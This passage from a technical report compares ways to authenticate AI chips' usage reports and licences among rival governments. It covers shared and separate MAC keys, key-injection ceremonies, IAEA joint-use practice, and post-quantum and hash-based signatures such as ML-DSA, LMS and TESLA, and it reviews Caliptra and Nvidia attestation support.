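If three rival governments each hold a separate key, each can check a report, but they cannot prove to a fourth state that it is genuine. China can check its own tag, see that the report is genuine and still announce that the tag was wrong. The United States can say that its tag was correct, but the fourth state cannot verify either claim. Agreement between rivals is stronger evidence than one government's word, because rivals are unlikely to have invented the same report together. A joint verdict under a divided key gives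 an outsider much the same assurance, but any one rival can block it by refusing to take part. With separate keys, the others can still check the report.

Giving each government its own key does not protect against an owner who opens the chip, because all three keys are in the same silicon. An owner who extracts them can pass every government's checks.

### Why short tags for many verifiers amount to signatures

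Each new verifier adds 32 bytes to the message, which is tolerable for a few states but not if every cloud customer and research institute should be able to check it. A single short tag that every verifier could check would be better, provided that no group of verifiers could use their keys to forge a tag that another would accept. Boneh, Durfee and Franklin proved in *Lower Bounds for Multicast Message Authentication* that any such scheme can be turned into a digital signature scheme.

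Suppose there are *n* verifiers and the tag is only *n* − 80 bits long.

1. Toss a coin for each verifier and publish the keys of those that come up heads. This list is the public key.
2. Anyone accepts a tag as a signature if it passes the check with every published key.
3. If a forged tag also passes with an unpublished key, the verifiers on the list could have fooled somebody outside it. The scheme was supposed to prevent that.
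4. The forged tag must therefore pass with the published keys and no others. For a given message, each tag passes with one particular set of keys. There are 2ⁿ possible sets but only 2ⁿ⁻⁸⁰ tags, so the chance that any tag fits the randomly chosen set is at most 1 in 2⁸⁰.

The bound does not matter for three states. It would apply to a 96-byte (768-bit) tag only if there were at least 848 verifiers. For a million verifiers, any tag shorter than about 125 kilobytes would amount to a signature. Boneh and colleagues conclude that nobody is likely to find a short alternative that requires much less computation without an unexpected advance in signature design. A scheme that has to convince the public may as well use signatures.

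The chip can send fewer tags if only small groups of verifiers collude. In *Multicast Security*, Canetti, Garay and colleagues proposed a construction in which verifiers' sets of keys overlap. For example, six verifiers could each receive a different pair from a set of four keys, and the chip would send four tags instead of six. No verifier has both of another's keys, so none can forge a message to another on its own. But the verifier with keys 1 and 2 and the verifier with keys 3 and 4 have all four keys between them, so together they can forge a message to anyone.

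Overlapping keys save no space for a group of states. By Boneh and colleagues' formula, protecting 100 verifiers against coalitions of two, with a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of failure, takes about 1,040 bytes. Giving each verifier a separate 80-bit tag takes 1,000 bytes and withstands coalitions of any size. With a million verifiers, overlapping keys take about 3 kilobytes and separate tags about 10 megabytes, but it would be rash to assume that no three verifiers in a group that large collude.

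### Who puts the keys into the chips

Divided and separate keys both depend on putting the keys into the chips without anyone copying them. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, largely for American companies, and a machine there that writes keys into chips handles every key. If the United States obtained a copy of China's keys from that machine, it could answer China's challenges on behalf of any chip, and China might never find out.

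One remedy is a joint ceremony in which each state connects its own random number generator to the chip. For a divided key, the chip receives three random values and adds them bit by bit:

*k* = *r*₁ ⊕ *r*₂ ⊕ *r*₃.

Anyone who lacks one of the values knows nothing about *k*. If each state keeps only its own value, using the key requires all three. If each also gives a copy to one partner, any two together have the whole key, as in Morita and colleagues' scheme. With separate keys, each state writes its own key into the chip. At one second per chip, a single station would need nearly 12 days to process a million chips.

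The values still travel along wires in the factory's equipment, where a hidden tap could record all three. The states could encrypt the values only if the chip already held a key, so they would have to jointly inspect and guard the equipment.

Adding the keys after manufacture keeps them away from the factory. The maker could build each chip with an empty slot for each state and send the chips to a neutral site before sale, where the states would write their keys. Each slot would accept one key and then lock permanently. The states would have to watch the shipment, because anyone who reached a chip first could fill an empty slot. They would also have to watch one another at the site, since a state's key-writing device might try to read the keys already in the chip. A spare slot would let another state join later if it could get access to the chips.

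Replacing injected keys with a PUF makes the problem worse in one respect, because a PUF's response exists as soon as the chip works, whereas an injected key does not exist until the ceremony. The factory could record the response before the other states arrive, and reading it leaves no trace. States that wanted a PUF's protection would have to combine its output with random values of their own.

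A chip could also contain a hidden circuit that leaks its keys. Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. To get 10,000 chips out of a million, a smuggler would need the circuit in 1% of them, and a sample of 299 would then include at least one such chip with 95% probability. Imaging destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each the sample would cost about $9 million. A rival government should choose the sample after the chips have received their keys, so that the factory cannot prepare chips without the circuit for the inspection.

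Imaging cannot reveal whether someone copied a key. It also requires a design to compare the images with, and an American maker would be very unlikely to show China the complete layout of its best chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest publishing the design of their guarantee processor and monitoring its supply chain to the satisfaction of all parties. This would be easier than publishing the design of the whole chip, but something could still be hidden in the rest of the chip.

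### Jointly used equipment in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors already share equipment with parties they do not fully trust. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, often works with national or regional inspectorates such as the European Union's Euratom. They share instruments in automated plants because installing a second expensive set would waste money and expose more staff to radiation.

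*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the IAEA's approach to equipment it uses jointly with a partner. The instruments, including their sensors and cables, sit in enclosures that reveal tampering. The IAEA closes these with its own seals or with "common seals", and the partner cannot open them unless the agency is present. Only the agency may approve and install software updates. The equipment authenticates its data cryptographically before anyone could alter them.

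Tolk and Zendel say that partners often ask why the IAEA does not trust them. Such trust would let partners alter the equipment or the data, and the agency's conclusions would no longer be independent. Unless its Director General orders otherwise, the agency has to treat the partner as a potential adversary that has a state's resources and knows everything about the system except the passwords and the secret or private keys. This assumption holds only if the partner does not have those keys.

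The arrangement therefore divides control unequally. It works because the partner accepts an agency with more authority than itself, and no such agency exists for AI chips. States that would accept one could let it keep the keys, so they would not need secret sharing. An arrangement between rivals that insisted on equal control would more closely resemble the chain of separate authentication channels that Sandia developed for test-ban sensors.

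Two of the agency's rules would still be useful for chips. Tolk and Zendel advise against sharing measurements until the plant operator declares its own figures, because an operator who saw them first could adjust its declaration to exploit measurement errors. If a chip's meter were accurate to within 5%, an owner who read its reports in advance could understate usage by almost that much without contradicting them. The chips should therefore encrypt their reports, and owners should declare their usage before the states reveal the readings. The agency also found that adding authentication to a finished design is expensive and sometimes impossible, which is a reason to include slots for several states' keys before selling the chips.

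### When a state withdraws

If each state has separate keys, a state that leaves can delete or even publish its own without affecting the other states' checks. If the states instead divide one key and need all three shares to use it, a departing state can end everyone's checks by destroying its share. A backup of that share helps only if someone else holds it, and the holder could then take the state's place in a forgery.

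If two shares are enough, the remaining states can continue, though with Morita and colleagues' protocol they would first have to switch to another method of joint computation. They can also make the departed state's share obsolete by choosing a new line through the same key, which, as Shamir points out, gives everyone new shares. In the earlier example, a new slope of 12 changes the American share from 10 to 54. If China left with its old share of 75 and later stole the new American one, it would compute 2 × 54 − 75 = 33 instead of 42. But if the United States had kept a copy of its old share, China could steal that copy and recover the key.

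Withdrawal is more dangerous for usage licences, because chips stop working without them. Petrie and colleagues say that a quorum of states could hold the power to set a chip's rules, and that chips could stop working unless they installed an update about every three months. If the quorum could not agree on an update, every chip it controlled would stop within about three months, including those of states that had kept to the agreement.

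Licences can at least avoid joint computation, so the states need not rely on a shared protocol that could break down. The chip could hold a separate key for each of the three states and unlock when it receives valid tags from any two. No state could then unlock a chip alone or stop the other two from unlocking it. Two states could still cut off the third, so it might refuse to buy such chips.

No way of dividing the keys helps if the state leaving the agreement has the chips on its territory. It can disconnect them from the network, turn inspectors away, and keep using the chips unless they need licences to run.

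## Public verification without factoring or elliptic curves

Anyone who checks a MAC must hold a secret, and this is the only reason rival governments have to divide keys. Signatures can be checked without a secret, but a quantum computer could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that chips use today. Even then, chips would have to share secrets with their verifiers only if every other kind of signature failed too.

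### A signature on one bit

Anyone can compute a one-way function *f* on an input *x*, but nobody who sees only *f*(*x*) can feasibly find an input that produces it. Cryptographers believe that the hash function SHA-256 is one-way, even against a quantum computer. In 1979 Leslie Lamport described a way to sign messages that needs only a one-way function.

Suppose a chip has to report one bit at the end of the day, 0 if it was idle and 1 if it ran.

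1. Before sale, the chip picks two random 32-byte secrets, *a*₀ and *a*₁, and the maker publishes *f*(*a*₀) and *f*(*a*₁).
2. To report a 1, the chip reveals *a*₁.
3. Anyone can compute *f*(*a*₁) and compare it with the published value.

A verifier that has seen *a*₁ still cannot find *a*₀, so it cannot change the report to "idle". To sign a longer report, the chip hashes it to 256 bits and uses a separate pair of secrets for each bit. The public key is then 16 kilobytes and the signature 8 kilobytes, and both can be used for only one report. If the chip kept reusing the secrets, it would eventually reveal both halves of most pairs, and a forger could sign almost anything.

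A usage licence can be much smaller, because "keep running" is a one-bit message. The authority could pick a random value for each chip, hash it 60 times and store the final result, *x*₀, in the chip. It would reveal *x*₁, whose hash is *x*₀, in the first month, *x*₂ in the second, and so on for five years. Each licence takes 32 bytes, the same as a MAC, and an owner who reads the chip's memory finds nothing that helps to forge the next one. The chip must permanently record which value it accepted last, a weakness this scheme shares with Petrie's licence counter.

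### Rompel's theorem

Lamport's scheme needs new public values for every message. John Rompel proved in *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures* (1990) that any one-way function is enough to build a signature scheme in which one public key works for many messages and a forger fails even after choosing messages for the signer to sign.

Conversely, every secure signature scheme contains a one-way function. The scheme computes its public key from a random number, and anyone who could reverse that computation could turn the public key into a working private key.

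Rompel built signatures from a one-way function using a method from Moni Naor and Moti Yung. Their signer signs each message along with a hash of the Lamport values for the next one, so the first public key can be used to verify all the later ones. This needs a hash function for which nobody who is given one input can find a second with the same output. Some one-way functions lack this property, such as Rompel's example of a function that ignores half its input. He repairs such functions in stages, first making some of the matching inputs hard to find, then most of them, then all.

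The result proves that a construction exists but does not give a practical design. One stage runs 2*n*⁵ copies of the function side by side. For a function with 256-bit inputs, Rompel's padding makes *n* equal to 1,290, so the stage needs about seven quadrillion copies. *On Constructing Universal One-Way Hash Functions from Arbitrary One-Way Functions* notes that nobody had published a complete proof of Rompel's construction. Cryptographers nevertheless accept the result and have since simplified it.

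The theorem matters here because MACs also need one-way functions, except for those like Wegman and Carter's, which use up fresh secret numbers with every message. If someone could work backwards from a list of nonces and tags to a key that produces them, they could impersonate a chip using recordings of its answers. A quantum computer that could reverse every one-way function would therefore break HMAC along with all signatures. If HMAC survives, some signature scheme does too. Chips would therefore not have to share secrets just because today's signatures fall, and the choice between MACs and signatures depends on cost.

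### The standardised signatures

NIST has approved several signature schemes that avoid factoring and elliptic curves.

ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, relies on lattice problems. In simplified form, the public key is a table of numbers *A* and the result *t* = *A* · *s* + *e*, where *s* and *e* are secret lists of small numbers. School algebra would recover *s* if it weren't for the errors *e*, which leave no known efficient method for classical or quantum computers. The public key is 1,312 bytes and the signature 2,420 bytes in the smallest version, ML-DSA-44, and 2,592 and 4,627 bytes in the largest, ML-DSA-87. The private key is larger still, but a draft on constrained devices from the IETF, which writes internet standards, notes that a device can store the seed from which it computes its identity and attestation keys. The seed is 32 bytes, so the chip protects no more secret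 data than it would with a MAC. ML-DSA is the natural choice for attestation because a chip can sign any number of times without keeping count.

SLH-DSA, from the same year, relies only on a hash function. It arranges a huge number of one-time keys in a tree of trees and picks among them so that harmful reuse is very unlikely, so the signer again does not have to keep count. The smallest version has a public key of only 32 bytes, but each signature is 7,856 bytes long and takes about two million hash computations to produce. Versions that sign faster have signatures of 17,088 bytes or more. A chip could attest this way once a day, though hourly reports would be wasteful. SLH-DSA suits licences and firmware better, because the authority does the slow signing and the chip needs only a couple of thousand hashes to check the signature.

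LMS and XMSS, which NIST approved in 2020, also rely on hash functions. Their signatures are smaller because the signer keeps count of the one-time keys it has used and never reuses one. With about a million one-time keys, an LMS public key takes 56 bytes and a signature 1,772 bytes; for XMSS the figures are 68 and 2,820 bytes. A million keys are enough for hourly reports for 120 years. But a chip that loses count, for example because its owner cuts the power at the right moment, could sign two reports with the same one-time key, which would make forgery possible. Creating the million LMS keys also takes about nine billion hashes, or two and a half hours at a million per second. These schemes are therefore awkward for attestation but work well for licences and firmware, where the authority signs in a guarded module and the chip only checks.

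| Method | Security rests on | Public key | Signature or tag | Hourly reports from a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC | Hash function and a shared secret | None | 32 bytes | 32 MB |
| LMS, a million signatures | Hash function | 56 bytes | 1,772 bytes | 1.8 GB |
| XMSS, a million signatures | Hash function | 68 bytes | 2,820 bytes | 2.8 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | Lattices | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 2.4 GB |
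| ML-DSA-87 | Lattices | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 4.6 GB |
| SLH-DSA, smallest | Hash function | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 7.9 GB |

Size is not a serious objection to using signatures in attestation. An ML-DSA-87 signature is about 145 times as long as a MAC, but sending the whole fleet's hourly signatures would take an average of only 10 megabits per second.

### Which chips support them

The most relevant hardware is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, which is a small block inside a larger chip that measures the chip's firmware and holds its identity. According to ABI Research, the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware consortium, released the circuit design of version 2.1 in October 2025. The CHIPS Alliance's specification, *Caliptra*, covers data-centre GPUs among other devices and calls for two signatures on each certificate, one with the elliptic curve P-384 and one with ML-DSA-87.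 Microsoft reports that the ML-DSA accelerator is protected against side-channel attacks, such as the power measurements that exposed KeeLoq and SIM keys.

The specification is still a draft with unfinished passages, and it does not cover attacks that open the chip's package. Caliptra offers one defence against theft of the chip's secret at the factory. After delivery, somebody can permanently write new random values into two 16-byte slots, and on the next reset the chip computes a new identity from them. A thief who had copied the original secret could not compute this identity. CHIPS Alliance intends the slots for the owner, but an inspector could fill one before the owner receives the chip.

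NVIDIA's documents are less encouraging. Its attestation guidance for networking devices, last updated in December 2025, lists P-384 as the only signature algorithm (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends the same system to newer parts, including the NVLink6 switch chip that connects GPUs, and still uses version 1.1 of the attestation protocol, which has no quantum-resistant signatures. In the GB200 system, which links Blackwell GPUs, every attesting part of the switch tray signs with P-384, according to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*. One certificate reproduced on an IETF wiki uses an elliptic-curve signature to authenticate reference measurements of a networking chip. It is valid for 15 years, so it will expire after the 2035 cut-off in NIST's draft timetable or very shortly before it.

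There is less public evidence about the GPUs themselves than about these neighbouring components. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but does not name the algorithms. It also describes how the GPU and its driver agree on a key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard method that Shor's algorithm breaks too. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, attestation of a single Blackwell GPU works exactly as it does on the older Hopper generation. Nvidia has since put the Vera Rubin platform into production with hardware attestation, but its announcement describes the benefits rather than the algorithms. Until Nvidia says otherwise, a regulator should assume that Nvidia's GPUs sign only with elliptic curves.

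Smaller processors have adopted quantum-resistant protection sooner. The i.MX 95, an embedded chip from NXP, can check its start-up software with both an elliptic-curve and an ML-DSA signature. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, can use a separate security chip whose firmware updates have quantum-resistant protection, according to the trade publication Industry EMEA. The main obstacle for AI chips therefore seems to be design cycles rather than a lack of suitable circuits.

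### Publishing the key after the message

TESLA, a protocol for broadcasting authenticated messages, is an intermediate option between MACs and signatures. The sender authenticates each message with a MAC key and publishes the key a little later. Receivers store each message until the key arrives. They need no secrets, only clocks accurate enough to tell that a message arrived before the sender published its key.

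The keys form a chain like the monthly licences above. The sender picks the last key at random and hashes it repeatedly to get the earlier ones, so that *K*₁ = H(*K*₂) and *K*₀ = H(*K*₁). Receivers start with an authentic copy of *K*₀. When the sender later reveals *K*₁, receivers check that its hash is *K*₀ and then use it to check the stored message. Knowing *K*₁ does not help anyone find *K*₂, the key that protects the next message.

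Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has used TESLA to authenticate its public signal in regular operation since July 2025. The satellites send 40-bit tags for their navigation data and reveal the key about 30 seconds later. A forger has to produce the tag before then, and a guess has about a one in a trillion chance of being right. The satellites have only 20 bits per second available for authentication, so an ML-DSA-44 signature would take 16 minutes to transmit, which is too long to sign every message. But Galileo protects the start of the key chain with an elliptic-curve signature, and anyone who forged that signature with a quantum computer could start a false chain.

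Chips would not have that weakness if the maker recorded each chip's *K*₀ at the factory. For a million chips, this register would take 32 megabytes, as much as the database of MAC keys, but the regulator could publish it. The scheme would also work well for location checks. The chip would immediately answer a nonce with a MAC under its current key, and the landmark server would record when the answer arrived. Anyone could check the MAC once the chip revealed the key, so the server would not need to hold secrets, unlike one that stores authentication vectors.

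A chip's owner might be able to speed up its clock, whereas a spoofer cannot reach the clocks on Galileo's satellites. A chip with a fast clock would reveal its key too early, and the owner could use the key to tag a false report before the deadline. The regulator could solve this by supplying the time itself. Suppose reports are due on the hour. At ten past, the regulator reveals the next value of its own hash chain and rejects any tag that arrives after that. The chip checks the value against the previous one and only then reveals its key. The regulator has to guard one secret, the end of its own chain, instead of a million.

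TESLA suits licences poorly because the chip is the receiver. The chip's owner could hold back the authority's message until the key was public, then use the key to forge a licence and deliver that instead. A chip without a trustworthy clock could not detect the forgery.

### Why the records expire

Once a TESLA key is public, anyone can compute a correct tag for any report from the period the key covers. Correct tags would therefore prove no more than ordinary MACs in the dispute over the 60-day training run.

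The tags are convincing only if there is evidence that they existed before the keys were released. Each hour, after the reports are made and before the keys are released, the government could hash all 5,000 reports and tags together and send the 32-byte result to the international body. Over 60 days the body would store 1,440 hashes, or 46 kilobytes. If the government later produced the reports, the body could check them against the hashes and would know that only the chips, or someone who had extracted their secrets, could have made the tags. This check relies on the body's record of when each hash arrived, so it proves nothing to an outsider who does not trust that record. Reports that nobody timestamped before the keys were released permanently lose their value as evidence, whereas a signature remains convincing for as long as the scheme is unbroken and the key is secret.

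TESLA gives the regulator and its allies roughly the same benefits as separate keys for each state, without any keys to steal. It does not replace a signature in an unforeseen dispute.

### What is left of the case for MACs

MACs take up less silicon than signature checking, which matters if a chip has thousands of separate circuits that each check a licence. A block in Petrie's main design has about 40,000 transistors. Holding one ML-DSA-44 signature in ordinary on-chip memory, at six transistors per bit, would take 116,000. For 10,000 blocks, that is 1.16 billion transistors, about 1.5% of an H100, not counting the arithmetic circuits. A round of licences for one chip would grow from 160 kilobytes with AES to 24 megabytes with ML-DSA-44. LMS is a better fit, because a block can check the signature piece by piece with little more than a hashing circuit, but a round would still take about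 18 megabytes. Symmetric keys therefore offer a real saving in this design. The saving hardly matters for attestation, because the chip needs only one signing circuit, and a GPU already needs a circuit or program to check signatures on its firmware.

Computing a MAC also takes a short, nearly constant time. ML-DSA signing time varies because the algorithm discards any result that might reveal something about the private key and then tries again. ML-DSA-87 needs about four attempts on average, and roughly one signature in 400 needs more than 20. If an attempt took 0.1 milliseconds, 20 of them would make a chip look 200 kilometres farther away in a location check. The verifier could repeat the check and keep the fastest answer. Alternatively, the chip could pick a random key in advance, answer the verifier's nonce immediately with a MAC under that key, and afterwards reveal the key and sign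 it together with the nonce. The timed part would then be as fast as any MAC without any verifier holding a secret, so the need for speed doesn't justify sharing a MAC key.

Diversity is a stronger argument. Petrie wants some symmetric blocks because experts are still reviewing the quantum-resistant public-key algorithms. In 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, one of the three signature finalists in NIST's competition, in a weekend on a laptop. ML-DSA, another finalist, has held up, but it relies on lattices, and a similar attack on those would make the signatures of a whole fleet of chips worthless. SLH-DSA and LMS signatures would survive such an attack as well as shared keys would, because they rely on hash functions, as HMAC does. Caliptra's double signatures protect against a flaw in one of their two algorithms, provided that the verifier requires both and a quantum computer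 has not already broken the elliptic-curve half. A MAC could still be useful alongside a signature. Requiring both adds 32 bytes to each report, and a thief who steals the MAC keys gains nothing without the signing keys.

The last argument is that signatures are easier than shared keys to introduce safely on chips already in data centres, which cannot get new circuits. ML-DSA can run as ordinary software, so a firmware update could in principle have each GPU create a new key pair inside its security processor. The GPU would sign the new public key with its old elliptic-curve key, and the regulator would record it. This has to happen before anyone can forge the old signature, but a recording of the exchange would be harmless even after that, because it contains only public keys. A shared key sent to the same chips over an elliptic-curve connection would be as exposed as an eSIM's.

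The exception would be a chip that left the factory with a secret the maker had also recorded, which a firmware update could start using for MACs straight away. Nvidia's Jetson Orin and Thor have permanent slots for symmetric keys, as NVIDIA's *Security Keys List* shows, but the company that builds the device programs them, so under export controls the suspect might know the key. It is not publicly known whether Nvidia has kept any such secrets for its data-centre GPUs. Neither kind of update helps if the GPU checks its firmware with an elliptic-curve key fixed in the hardware, because a forger could still load altered firmware.
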